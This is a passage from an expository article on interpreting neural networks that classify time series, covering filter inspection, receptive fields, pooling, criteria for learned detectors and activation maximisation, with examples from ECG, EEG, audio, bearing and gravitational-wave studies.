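# Interpretability of neural networks for time-series classification: the methods, and how far they reveal what a network has learned to detect

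## One-dimensional signal classifiers and what counts as a learned detector

A time series is an ordered list of measurements, such as the voltage between electrodes on a patient's chest or the acceleration of a motor housing. It can have one input channel or several. Time-series classification assigns the series a label, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "damaged bearing". Engineers long relied on hand-designed features or compared a new series with stored ones. Neural networks instead learn their features from the raw measurements. In *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues trained 8,730 networks on 97 datasets. The best type of network was not significantly more or less accurate than the strongest conventional method of the time, an ensemble of 37 classifiers.

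A network that labels ECGs correctly may respond to the heart's rhythm, or to a quirk of the recording machine that happens to go with the diagnosis. Interpretability methods try to find out which properties of the signal the network has learned to detect, since its accuracy does not reveal them. Judging these methods means asking whether the features they expose are the ones the network uses, and whether those features match the concepts a practitioner would expect. Matching features to concepts is harder for signals than for photographs. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, note that anyone can check an explanation that traces the label "rooster" to the bird's comb, while a time series often means little without domain knowledge.

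### An ECG and a bearing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A normal beat produces a small bump, the P-wave, as the upper chambers activate. A tall, narrow spike, the QRS complex, follows as the lower chambers activate, and then a broader bump, the T-wave, as they recover. A cardiologist who suspects atrial fibrillation checks whether the P-waves are missing and whether the intervals between the R peaks, the high points of the QRS complexes, vary irregularly. Other diagnoses depend more on the width of the QRS complex or the level of the trace just after it.

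In a ball bearing, balls roll between an inner and an outer ring. If the outer ring has a small pit, every ball that passes strikes it, and an accelerometer on the housing picks up a short burst of ringing. If the outer ring is stationary and the contact angle is zero, the number of bursts per second is (*n*/2) × *f* × (1 − *d*/*D*), where *n* is the number of balls, *d* is their diameter, *D* is the diameter of the circle their centres follow, and *f* is the number of shaft turns per second. With nine balls, a ratio *d*/*D* of 0.2 and 30 turns a second, the rate is 108 bursts a second. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the rate is 162. Maintenance engineers call these rates fault frequencies and would expect a competent classifier to depend on them.

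Some of these concepts describe local shape, such as the width of a QRS complex or the ringing of one burst. Others describe timing over a longer stretch, such as the regularity of the beat or the rate of the bursts. Convolutional networks, which Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found to be the most common type in the classification literature, process the two very differently.

### From filter to class score

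A convolutional network applies filters, which are short lists of weights, to the time series. It places a filter over the first few samples, multiplies each weight by the matching sample and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter one sample along and repeats the calculation. The resulting sums form the filter's feature map, which is itself a time series.

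Take the filter [-1, 2, -1], with no bias, and the signal [0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0], which contains one small spike. The filter fits in six places:

| Samples under the filter | Sum of products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature map is [-1, -1, 4, -1, -1, 0]. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero, so only the 4 remains. Global average pooling then reduces the map to its mean, 4/6 or about 0.67. Each class has a weight for each filter's average, and the class score is the weighted sum plus a bias. If the class "spike" has a weight of 3 and a bias of −1, its score is 3 × 4/6 − 1 = 1. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. If the class "no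 spike" scores 0, the probability of "spike" is about 0.73.

Training adjusts all these weights step by step to reduce the error on labelled examples. A standard network in Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' comparison has three such layers, with 128 filters of length 8, then 256 of length 5, then 128 of length 3. It pads the signal with zeros so that the feature maps keep the input's length, and it rescales each map before the ReLU. From the second layer on, a filter spans all the feature maps of the layer below, so a second-layer filter has 5 × 128 = 640 weights. It is easy to see that [-1, 2, -1] picks out a sample higher than its neighbours, but harder to tell what 640 weights pick out when they apply to the outputs of other filters.

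### The receptive field, and what pooling discards

Each further layer widens the receptive field, which is the stretch of input that can influence one value. For filters that move one sample at a time, *InceptionTime* (Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues, 2019) gives its length as 1 plus the sum of (*k* − 1) over all layers, where *k* is the layer's filter length. Three layers with filters of length 8, 5 and 3 have a receptive field of 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14 samples.

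The time that 14 samples cover depends on the sampling rate. In an ECG with 500 samples a second, they last 28 milliseconds, roughly a third of a normal QRS complex, so no unit before the pooling step can respond to the whole complex, let alone to the absence of a P-wave before it. At 100 samples a second, the field covers 140 milliseconds, which is long enough to include the complex but not the next beat, most of a second away. In a vibration signal with 12,000 samples a second, 14 samples cover about a millisecond of ringing, while bursts at 108 a second are 111 samples apart. Deeper networks have larger fields. By the same formula, nine layers that repeat the 8-5-3 pattern three times have a field of 40 samples, and InceptionTime, with six layers whose longest filters have 40 weights, has a field of 235.

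Pooling then discards the order of the units' responses. With two spikes in the example signal, [1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1], the average doubles to 1.33. It is also 1.33 when the two spikes are closer together, [0, 1, 3, 1, 1, 3, 1, 0], and when there is a single spike of twice the original height, [0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0]. With this filter alone, a network therefore cannot separate regular beats from irregular ones, or frequent weak bursts from rarer strong ones. Other filters can resolve some of the confusion between number and height but, apart from small effects at the ends of the signal, no set of averages records the spacing of events further apart than the receptive field.

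Losing the position of a feature is often useful. For example, a recording can start at any point in the heartbeat. *dCAM* (2022) describes the benefit as invariance to the position of the features that separate the classes. However, *Learnable Dynamic Temporal Pooling for Time Series Classification* (2021) argues that the same local pattern can mean different things at different times. Satellite data support this. *Temporal Convolutional Neural Network for the Classification of Satellite Image Time Series* (2018) compared pooling schemes and found that global averaging reduced accuracy the most, plausibly because the date of a change in vegetation helps to identify the crop.

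Ismail Fawaz and colleagues tested networks on artificial series whose class depended only on where a pattern appeared. The pattern took up a tenth of the series, and the rest was low-level noise. Networks needed longer receptive fields for longer series, and once the field covered the entire input, they could tell the two positions apart despite the averaging. On real data from the 85 datasets of a public archive, a shallower network did significantly worse, but a deeper one did no better, probably because it overfitted the small training sets.

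For ECGs, *Optimizing Neural Network Scale for ECG Classification* (2023) argues that a small receptive field holds enough information for accurate classification and that a large one can reduce accuracy. If a field shorter than one beat is enough to label a rhythm disorder, the network may label it correctly without any unit that measures the interval between beats, which is the cardiologist's criterion.

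### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes the samples in order, updating a list of numbers, the hidden state, at each step from the new sample and the previous state. Over the steps, each number in the state forms a time series that an analyst can inspect much like a feature map, except that its receptive field covers every sample so far. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that recurrent networks are rarely used for time-series classification. These networks are better suited to making a prediction at every time step than to giving the whole series one label, the training signal fades over long series, and the step-by-step computation is hard to run in parallel.

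A transformer cuts the signal into samples or short patches and turns each into a vector. Each attention head then computes weighted averages of the vectors across all positions, with weights that depend on how well pairs of vectors match. A single layer can therefore link two heartbeats a thousand samples apart. Theissler and colleagues caution that quite different attention weights can produce the same output, so the weights may not explain that output.

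### Three conditions for a detector

A unit, meaning one filter, neuron or attention head, is a detector of a pattern if it responds to the pattern (response), it responds to little else (selectivity), and the network's decision depends on its response (use). The filter [-1, 2, -1] responds to a spike, since its output peaks exactly where the spike is. Calling it a spike detector also requires evidence of selectivity and use.

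A detector has to respond to its pattern across the forms the pattern takes in practice. The spike filter meets this condition only moderately well, since its maximum output falls from 4 to 2 on a gentler peak of the same height, [0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0]. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) tested the condition thoroughly on units of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, using artificial curves of varying orientation and radius. The best of these curves drove the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on ordinary images, and the units tolerated a wide range of radii and changes of colour.

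The spike filter is not selective. Its pooled average for pure jitter, [0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1], is 1.0, higher than the 0.67 it gives for the spike. It also responds to a step from 0 to 3, with an output of 3. An analyst who looked only at the strongest response in a set of clean recordings might miss this. For this reason, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) samples images from ten evenly spaced bands of activation instead of taking only the top ones. Even a well-studied unit can look less selective when weaker activations are included. Cammarata and colleagues sorted more than 800 images by hand without looking at the activations. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of one unit's activation, weighted by how often each level of activation occurs. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

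The third condition, use, is that the network's decision depends on the unit's response. If both classes in the worked example gave the spike filter a weight of 3, the unit would still respond to a spike, but its response would raise both scores equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. Evidence about what excites a unit therefore cannot establish use. When Cammarata and colleagues claim "causality" for their curve units, they mean that the curve itself makes the unit fire, not something that tends to accompany curves. This does not establish whether InceptionV1 needs the unit to recognise a clock. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* includes use in its definition. Under that definition, a unit has a single meaning only if it corresponds to one causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation.

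A detector can be spread across several units. Suppose one filter, [-1, 1, 0], responds to a rise and another, [0, 1, -1], responds to a fall. On the example signal, their feature maps after the ReLU are [0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 2, 1, 0, 0]. An analyst who inspected the filters one by one would find no spike filter, but the next layer can add the two maps to get [0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0], which is largest at the spike, where the rise and the fall meet. This sum marks the same place as the output of [-1, 2, -1], although it also has a 1 on either side of the 4. The detector here is a direction in the layer's activations, and the three conditions apply to that direction.

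### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince an expert and still be wrong about the network. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction. If a network recognises atrial fibrillation from electrical interference in one hospital's machines, an explanation that highlights the missing P-waves is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that highlights the interference is faithful, but a cardiologist may well dismiss it as a failure of the method.

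Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, because people who could judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Nor does better performance by users show that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, although the maps have nothing to do with how the classifier makes its own. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists two ways to measure plausibility, which are checking the explanation's overlap with passages that people have marked and asking people directly. Time-series research often fails to separate plausibility from faithfulness. Theissler and colleagues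 found that researchers frequently support a new method with examples they selected themselves, which shows at most that its explanations are plausible.

The usual test of faithfulness is to erase the samples that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes. Signals have no obviously neutral value to use as a replacement, so a correct explanation can fail this test. In the spike example [0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0], the most important sample is surely the 3. Replacing it with 0 turns the two 1s beside it into small spikes. The filter now gives 2 twice instead of 4 once, so the average is still 0.67 and the class score does not change. Partly because every such test rests on assumptions that real models break, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask for which models and which inputs a method is faithful enough to be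 useful. The conditions for a detector should also be treated as a matter of degree, since no real unit is perfectly selective.

An explanation can be faithful to the network without being in terms a practitioner understands. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, distinguish structural opacity, not knowing how a model computes its output, from semantic opacity, the lack of any translation into the expert's terms. They write that a clinician may struggle with "timestep 47" but can reason about the "onset of tachycardia". In their view, any match between a trained network's internal features and human concepts is incidental unless the design enforces it. A unit can meet all three conditions for a pattern that no cardiologist or maintenance engineer has a name for.

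### Families of explanation methods

Surveys sort the methods differently. Theissler and colleagues sort them by what the user receives. Explanations by time point give each sample a relevance score, explanations by subsequence pick out short segments, and explanations by instance present whole series as examples. Decision rules, causal graphs between channels and formulas in temporal logic are grouped as "others". *Evaluating Simplification Algorithms for Interpretability of Time Series Classification* (2025) still refers to this scheme. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, instead sort by mechanism, for instance by whether a method passes a signal backwards through the network or perturbs the input. Methods that examine a network's internal representation, its units and activation directions, form a fourth family alongside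 time points, subsequences and instances, but Theissler's scheme has no separate class for them. The closest group in the older surveys is "model and data properties" in Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2020), *XAI Methods for Neural Time Series Classification*.

The families of methods test different conditions for a learned detector. Time-point methods test whether the network uses parts of the input, not whether it uses a particular unit. A saliency map with high scores on the QRS complex suggests that the class score depends on those samples, but it doesn't show which property of the samples matters or which units respond to that property. Class activation maps, which weight the last layer's feature maps by their importance for a class, have the same limit.

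Shapelets, the best-known subsequence method, are short segments whose distances from a series serve as the classifier's input. They satisfy the condition of use by construction because the classifier has no other input. For the same reason, they usually explain a classifier built around them rather than an already trained convolutional network. One study in Theissler and colleagues' survey instead clustered the segments that most strongly activated a trained network's units, which is evidence of response. Explanations by example can also address either response or use. A prototype, a typical member of a class, gives a loose idea of what the network responds to. A counterfactual, the smallest plausible change to a series that flips its label, tests whether the decision depends on the part that changed.

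Methods that work on the internal representation can together test all three conditions, but no single method tests them all. Filter inspection tests response, as does activation maximisation, which optimises an artificial input until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Probes are simple models that predict a named concept from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, which is weaker than showing that any unit responds to the concept, and much weaker than showing that the network uses it. Sparse autoencoders rewrite the activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single entries will be more selective than single units. To test use, an experimenter has to intervene by removing a unit, or by copying its activations from one input's run into another's, and then check whether the class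 score changes accordingly.

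## Inspecting filters and synthesising the signal a unit responds to

A filter in the first convolutional layer multiplies the raw signal, so an analyst can plot its weights as a short waveform and compare them with shapes in the data. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe how Lasko and colleagues did this with series of uric acid measurements from patients with gout or leukaemia. Their network's first-layer weights formed uphill and downhill ramps and other repeated motifs.

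### First-layer filters and their frequency responses

Long, oscillating filters are hard to judge as waveforms, so engineers describe them by their frequency response, the factor by which the filter multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave at each frequency. For a sine wave of frequency *f*, sampled *r* times a second, the two neighbours of any sample add up to 2 cos(2π*f*/*r*) times that sample, so the spike filter [-1, 2, -1] multiplies the wave by 2 − 2 cos(2π*f*/*r*). At 500 samples a second, the factor is 0.016 for a 10 Hz wave, 0.38 at 50 Hz and 4 at 250 Hz, the highest frequency this sampling rate can represent. The spike filter is therefore high-pass, which explains why it responded more strongly to jitter than to the spike.

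Short filters give only a coarse picture, because a filter with *L* weights can separate two frequencies only if they are at least roughly *r*/*L* apart, where *r* is the sampling rate. With eight weights and 500 samples a second, that is about 60 Hz, which is wider than the range that holds most of an ECG's energy. The clearest examples come from audio, where networks often have first-layer filters with hundreds of weights.

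In 2014, Dieleman and Schrauwen trained a network to tag music from the raw waveform instead of a spectrogram, which is a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time. The network was less accurate than one given spectrograms, but its first layer learned to split the sound into frequency bands. *Sample-level Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2017) reports that the centres of these bands rose slowly at first and then more and more steeply, much like scales of perceived pitch. *Learning Features of Music from Scratch* reports frequency-selective filters in networks that predict the notes in a recording.

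Not every network learns such tidy filters. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, found that ordinary first-layer filters often had noisy frequency responses or passed several unrelated bands. Their alternative, SincNet, allows only band-pass filters, which let through one range of frequencies. Each filter has the form

*g*[*n*] = 2*f*₂ sinc(2π*f*₂*n*) − 2*f*₁ sinc(2π*f*₁*n*), where sinc(*x*) = sin(*x*)/*x*.

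Training adjusts only each filter's lower limit *f*₁ and upper limit *f*₂, so a layer of 80 filters with 251 weights each has 160 adjustable numbers instead of 20,080.

Ravanelli and Bengio trained both kinds of network to recognise speakers and added up the frequency responses of all the filters in the first layer. SincNet's total had three peaks. One was in the range of the voice's pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women. The others were near 500 Hz and between 900 and 1,400 Hz, where the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels fall. The ordinary network's filters responded most to low frequencies, with no clear peaks at the resonances. Yet on the larger of two datasets, the ordinary network misidentified 1.00% of speakers, against 0.96% for SincNet, so a network can do nearly as well with filters that are hard to interpret phonetically. A high peak in SincNet's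 total means that many filters cover a band. It doesn't show that the decision depends on that band, because later layers determine how much each filter counts.

A second experiment gives better evidence, because Ravanelli and Bengio knew in advance which frequencies were useless. They added strong noise between 2.0 and 2.5 kHz to speech recordings and trained both networks to recognise the speech. By the end of training, both totals had a visible gap at the noisy band, and SincNet's appeared after only an hour of speech.

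A study of bearing vibration signals in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examined the outputs of the 32 first-layer filters instead of their weights. The researchers computed the spectrum of each output and compared the strongest frequencies in training and test recordings of an outer-ring fault. Each output's spectrum is the recording's spectrum multiplied by the filter's frequency response, so a peak at a fault-related frequency may come from the recording and reveal little about the filter.

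### Why deeper filters resist inspection

In deeper layers, a filter's weights no longer show directly which signal a unit responds to, because the ReLU comes between layers. Suppose that one first-layer filter, [-1, 1], responds to rises, another, [1, -1], responds to falls, and a second-layer unit adds their outputs after the ReLU. The unit's output is the size of the change in either direction, but adding the filters' weights and ignoring the ReLU gives [0, 0], as if the unit responded to nothing. A frequency response doesn't describe the unit either, because a sine wave at one frequency produces an output that repeats at twice that frequency.

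*Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks* (2017), a study of networks that decode EEG (electrical recordings of the brain from the scalp), warns that even first-layer weights can reflect noise in the input as well as the pattern that separates the classes. If one electrode records a brain rhythm plus mains hum and another records only the hum, the best filter subtracts the second signal from the first, so it gives a large weight to an electrode that does not record the rhythm.

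The study therefore measured how the units' activations varied with the phase and amplitude of each rhythm. Deep enough in the network, activations no longer depended on phase (the position of the peaks in time), and their dependence on amplitude levelled off. This happened in layer 2 for fast rhythms of 50 to 100 Hz, in layer 3 for 13 to 30 Hz and in layer 4 for 7 to 13 Hz. The deeper units thus responded to the strength of a rhythm regardless of when its peaks occurred, which plots of their weights would not have shown.

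### Deriving the preferred input

Activation maximisation searches for the input that activates a unit most, instead of inspecting the unit's weights. A single linear filter outputs the dot product of its weights *w* and the samples *x*, which equals ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos θ, where ‖*x*‖ is the norm of *x* (the square root of the sum of its squared values) and θ is the angle between the two vectors. Without a limit on *x*, the output has no maximum, since doubling the signal doubles the output. If the norm of *x* must be 1, the output is largest when θ is zero, so the optimal input is the filter divided by its norm.

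The filter [-1, 2, -1] has norm √6, so the best input of unit norm is [-0.41, 0.82, -0.41], which gives an output of √6, or about 2.45. The spike from the data, [1, 3, 1], gives only 1.21 when scaled to unit norm. Even in this simplest case, the best input exaggerates the pattern in the data by adding a dip on either side of the peak.

Deep units have no such formula, so the analyst climbs towards a maximum in small steps. Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, set out the procedure:

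1. Choose a unit and a starting signal, often random noise.
2. Run the signal through the trained network and compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each sample on the unit's activation. The network's weights stay fixed.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the signal.
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps has passed.

Truong and colleagues find the preferred input for a class by maximising the class score before the softmax. Maximising the probability after the softmax could instead produce an input that lowers the other class's score, which would show what the network treats as evidence against that other class.

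### Why the results are noisy, and what penalties do

Without further constraints, the procedure tends to produce jagged signals that look little like real data. The spike filter shows one way this can happen. Suppose we choose an eight-sample signal with a norm of 1 to maximise the filter's average output after the ReLU, as maximising a class score would. The best three-sample input, with zeros around it, gives an average of 0.54. A signal that alternates between +0.35 and −0.35 gives 0.71, because it excites the filter at every other position. Real recordings also tend to contain little energy at the highest frequencies, so training probably does little to restrain a network's response to them. Truong and colleagues compare the unconstrained results to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Yoshimura (2023), in *Research on Complex Activity Recognition in Industrial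 Domains*, notes that nobody seems to have thoroughly investigated the cause of the noise.

Synthesised waveforms that look like noise can still have informative spectra. Lee and colleagues applied gradient ascent to every layer of a music-tagging network whose filters were only three samples long. The waveforms were too noisy to interpret, so they computed the spectrum of each and sorted the filters by peak frequency. The first layer had three bands, the most that three weights can resolve. In higher layers, the peaks clustered at low frequencies and spread out at high ones. Sorting guarantees that the curve of peak frequencies rises, so only its bend is a finding. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (2017) repeated the analysis on music, speech and everyday sound scenes. The filters for sound scenes concentrated more on low frequencies and had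 simpler patterns. More filters covered low frequencies for music than for speech.

The usual remedy for noise is to subtract a penalty and maximise *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation, *R*(*x*) measures how unrealistic the signal looks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) still uses this form for an image classifier. Two penalties are standard:

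- A norm penalty, such as the sum of squared samples, stops the signal from growing without limit. For a linear filter it leaves the shape of the optimum alone and sets only its size.
- A total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring samples, often squared. It suppresses jitter, and it does change the shape.

When half the sum of squares is the only penalty, the best input for the spike filter is the filter itself, [-1, 2, -1]. If the analyst also subtracts half the sum of squared differences, the best input in a long signal becomes approximately [-0.07, -0.17, 0.55, -0.17, -0.07], with smaller values further out. The dips shrink from half the height of the peak to less than a third of it and spread over more samples. This smoothing comes entirely from the added penalty, since the filter is the same. For a deep unit, the analyst has no such formula for separating the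 penalty's effect from the unit's.

### Sequence Dreaming

Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, combined these ideas in a method they call Sequence Dreaming. It looks for the signal *x* that minimises

|*S*(*x*) − *S*(*T*)|² / |*S*(*T*)|² + λ₁ Σ|*xᵢ*|^α + λ₂ Σ|*xᵢ*₊₁ − *xᵢ*|^β + λ₃ (1/(*m* − 1)) Σ|*xᵢ*₊₁ − *xᵢ*|

where *S*(*x*) is the score of the chosen class, *S*(*T*) is a target score and *m* is the length of the series.

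The first term makes the optimisation seek a chosen level of activation instead of the maximum. Schlegel and colleagues aim either at the centre of the class, to get a typical signal, or at two to three times the average activation in the training data, to get an extreme one. The second term limits the range of values. With α = 6, the penalty is 0.016 for a sample of 0.5, 1 for a sample of 1, and 64 for a sample of 2, so it penalises outliers heavily while barely affecting ordinary values.

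The third term is total variation. The fourth, which Schlegel and colleagues call smoothness, is total variation with β = 1, divided by the number of gaps between samples. The exponent β sets how heavily large changes are penalised relative to small ones. With β = 2, a single jump of 3 adds 9 to the penalty, while three steps of 1 add only 3 in total, so optimisation favours ramps over jumps. With β = 1, both add 3. Schlegel and colleagues argue that total variation deals with local irregularities while the smoothness term balances the series as a whole.

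The result also depends on choices outside the formula. The search starts from a real training series, usually the one whose activation is closest to the average, so the output is a modified version of that series. The method blurs the signal, clips it to an allowed range and adds random noise when progress stalls. The analyst has to tune eight settings by grid search, and Schlegel and colleagues found some of them very sensitive to the dataset.

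They tested the method on FordA, a public collection of engine recordings, each 500 samples long and labelled by whether a fault is present. Their network had nine convolutional layers in three blocks and classified 95% of the test recordings correctly. They compared Sequence Dreaming with simpler versions and with a frequency-domain method that Ellis and colleagues had developed for EEG. To check whether a synthetic signal was typical, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, relative to the cloud's spread in that direction. They applied it to both the network's activations and the signals themselves.

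| | Activations, class 0 | Activations, class 1 | Signal, class 0 | Signal, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most distant training series | 5.18 | 4.61 | 55.5 | 33.9 |
| Ellis and colleagues' method | 1.36 | 1.38 | 23,842 | 54.3 |
| Sequence Dreaming, class centre | 1.63 | 1.32 | 124 million | 56 million |
| Loss without the smoothness term | 3.92 | 3.54 | 18 million | 8 million |
| Blurring and clipping, no penalties in the loss | 13.86 | 137.74 | 653 million | 75 million |

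The class-centre signal produced entirely ordinary activations but looked nothing like an engine recording. The huge distances are partly due to the measure, which Schlegel and colleagues consider unsuitable for raw series. Neighbouring samples in a real recording are usually so closely correlated that a trace of the wrong kind of jitter produces an enormous distance. Still, the gap between the two columns for each class is hard to dismiss. The version meant to produce extreme activation reached a distance of 8.41 for class 0, beyond any training series, but only 3.53 for class 1, well inside the normal range.

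Schlegel and colleagues suggest that the network has learned more abstract patterns than the recordings display, or has memorised some values. They also consider the periodic signals from Ellis and colleagues' method potentially misleading, because a network might recognise a class by something other than its rhythm. Alternatively, the network may respond in the same way to many very different signals, and the constraints determine which of them the search finds. If so, neither method has found *the* pattern for a class. FordA cannot show which explanation is correct, because it includes no description of what a fault looks like in the signal.

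### The gravitational-wave network

A more recognisable result came from physics, where theory predicts the shape of the signal. Two black holes spiralling into each other send out gravitational waves that grow in strength and frequency until the collision and then stop. LIGO's two observatories, at Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana, record these waves along with much stronger noise. *Interpreting a Machine Learning Model for Detecting Gravitational Waves* (Safarzadeh, Khan and colleagues, 2022) examined four networks of identical design that had found every black-hole merger reported in August 2017 without a false alarm.

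Each network has two branches, one per observatory. The branches are modified WaveNets, a design first used to generate audio, in which each filter has two weights and combines samples separated by a gap. Each branch has three blocks of 11 such layers. If the gap doubles from layer to layer within a block, as is usual in a WaveNet, the receptive field is 1 + 3 × 2,047 = 6,142 samples, or about 1.5 seconds at LIGO's rate of 4,096 samples a second. Two final layers combine the branches and give a probability for every time step. The training data were 1.1 million simulated one-second waveforms mixed with real detector noise. The target output was 1 before the merger and 0 after it.

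Safarzadeh and colleagues started from faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and adjusted it to excite a layer at time step 2,000, near the middle of the window. For each layer they maximised the total activation, and single units gave similar results. They minimised |1 − *a*|², where *a* is the activation, with no penalty for roughness, and stopped when this value fell below 0.01, which put the activation within 0.1 of the target. They repeated the search several times from fresh noise, with 20 runs for the last layer. The paper is inconsistent about the learning rate and optimiser. The main text gives 0.5 and Adam, while the caption for the early layers gives 0.1 and ordinary gradient descent.

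In the first layer, the preferred signals were spikes. Over the first ten layers they grew longer and more complex, in both branches. Safarzadeh and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where early units respond to edges and later ones to whole objects. But part of the progression follows from the design. A first-layer filter with two weights covers only two input samples, so its preferred signal has to be a spike whatever the network has learned. Because the gaps double with each layer, a tenth-layer unit can cover 1,024 samples. An untrained network would also produce longer signals in deeper layers, so comparing the two would have shown how much of the complexity came from training.

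At the last layer, the signal for the Hanford branch looked like a clean merger waveform, with the collision clearly marked. The signal for the Livingston branch was noisy and stretched over a longer period, and its plot needs a vertical scale four times as large. Safarzadeh and colleagues suggest that the Hanford branch specialises in the merger itself and the Livingston branch in longer-term features. They judged the resemblance to real waveforms by eye, citing a "distinct visual similarity" to the training examples. They didn't compute a match with simulated waveforms, although gravitational-wave searches routinely compare data with such templates.

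Two other analyses in the paper also suggest that the branches behave differently. Maps of all 12.9 million activations in one network showed that layers 20 to 45 of the Livingston branch stayed active whether the input held a merger, a noise glitch or plain noise, while the Hanford branch responded more sharply. The researchers also computed how strongly each output depended on each input sample. For a real merger at time step 3,000, the Hanford branch's outputs throughout the window depended on the samples around the merger, while the Livingston branch showed no clear dependence of this kind. When the researchers shifted the merger, the pattern moved with it.

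This makes it likely that the branches behave differently, but not that they divide the work as suggested. Safarzadeh and colleagues suspect the different noise at the two observatories plays a part. Training a network with the two inputs swapped would test this. If the clean waveform moved to the other branch, the noise would be the cause.

### Movement sensors and EEG

For accelerometers worn on the body, the main obstacle was unrealistic amplitude. Yoshimura found that plain activation maximisation drove a unit to about 15 times its activation on training data, with accelerations of 10 g, far beyond ordinary human movement. In *Preliminary Investigation of Visualizing Human Activity Recognition Neural Network*, Hara, Yoshimura and Maekawa (2019) had tried removing fast oscillations with a low-pass filter during the search. The signals became smoother but often kept their unnatural amplitude,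 possibly because filtering at every step disrupts the gradual increase in activation. Clipping the signal at 1.5 g did not work well either, because units differ in sensitivity and no single limit suits them all.

Yoshimura's later method, first published in 2021, limits the activations instead. Each unit gets a threshold two standard deviations above its mean non-zero activation on the training data. A penalty subtracts the average amount by which activations exceed the threshold from the search objective. Any activation above the threshold is also counted as equal to it, so raising the activation further does not improve the objective. Yoshimura combined these with norm and total variation penalties and started the search from a 2 Hz sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 g.

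Yoshimura tested the method on two public datasets, with 19 and 12 kinds of activity, and judged the synthetic signals by measurement as well as by eye. From each signal he took the stretch, equal in length to the unit's receptive field, that activated the unit most, and calculated its mean squared difference from the most similar stretches in the training data. His method could produce signals close to real movements. But this measure tests only whether a signal is plausible, and only the unit's activation is evidence of whether the signal is faithful to the unit. A method that returned a training recording would get a perfect score even if the unit barely responded to it.

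The recordings in these tests were one second long and had 30 samples, whereas EEG classifiers often work with hundreds or thousands. *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* reports that the earlier methods for short signals did not work well on longer ones. Ellis and colleagues handled longer signals by optimising the spectral content of the input instead of adjusting each time point separately. For a network that classified EEG recordings by sleep stage, this produced spectra that sleep researchers associate with each stage. The result for the waking class suggested that the network might rely on eye movements and other motion. The method reveals little about which waveforms matter or when they occur.

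Truong and colleagues worked only in the time domain, using penalties on total variation and absolute values, and small random shifts of the signal at each step. Their network predicted a person's sex from two seconds of raw EEG on 24 channels, with an accuracy of 80.6% per sample. They synthesised 20 signals per class, and only those for the male class had a distinct peak at 7 to 8 Hz. Real recordings from men and women differed between 5 and 8 Hz, but also around 10 Hz. The researchers conclude that the network relies mostly on the lower band. The match with real data shows that this band carries information about the class, but the network may also use the higher one, since the penalties may have favoured one rhythm over another in the synthesised signals.

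### Generative priors

An analyst can also restrict the search to signals that a generative network can produce, rather than penalising unrealistic ones. The network learns to turn a short list of random numbers into a realistic signal, and the search adjusts those numbers. Truong and colleagues proposed this for EEG but had not tried it. They suggested a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce signals that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They expected more realistic results because the approach does not "impose any prior constraints", but the generator is itself a strong constraint. If a classifier relies on an electrical artefact that the generator never learned to produce, the search cannot find it, and the analyst will see a clean brain rhythm instead.

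*Invertible Networks* describes a network built from layers that can run backwards, so one can choose an output and calculate an input that produces it, without a search or penalties. The same network can also learn to model the signals, which makes it both classifier and generator. This removes the risk that a separate generator obscures what the classifier has learned, but the method only helps to explain networks built this way.

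### From preferred stimulus to detector

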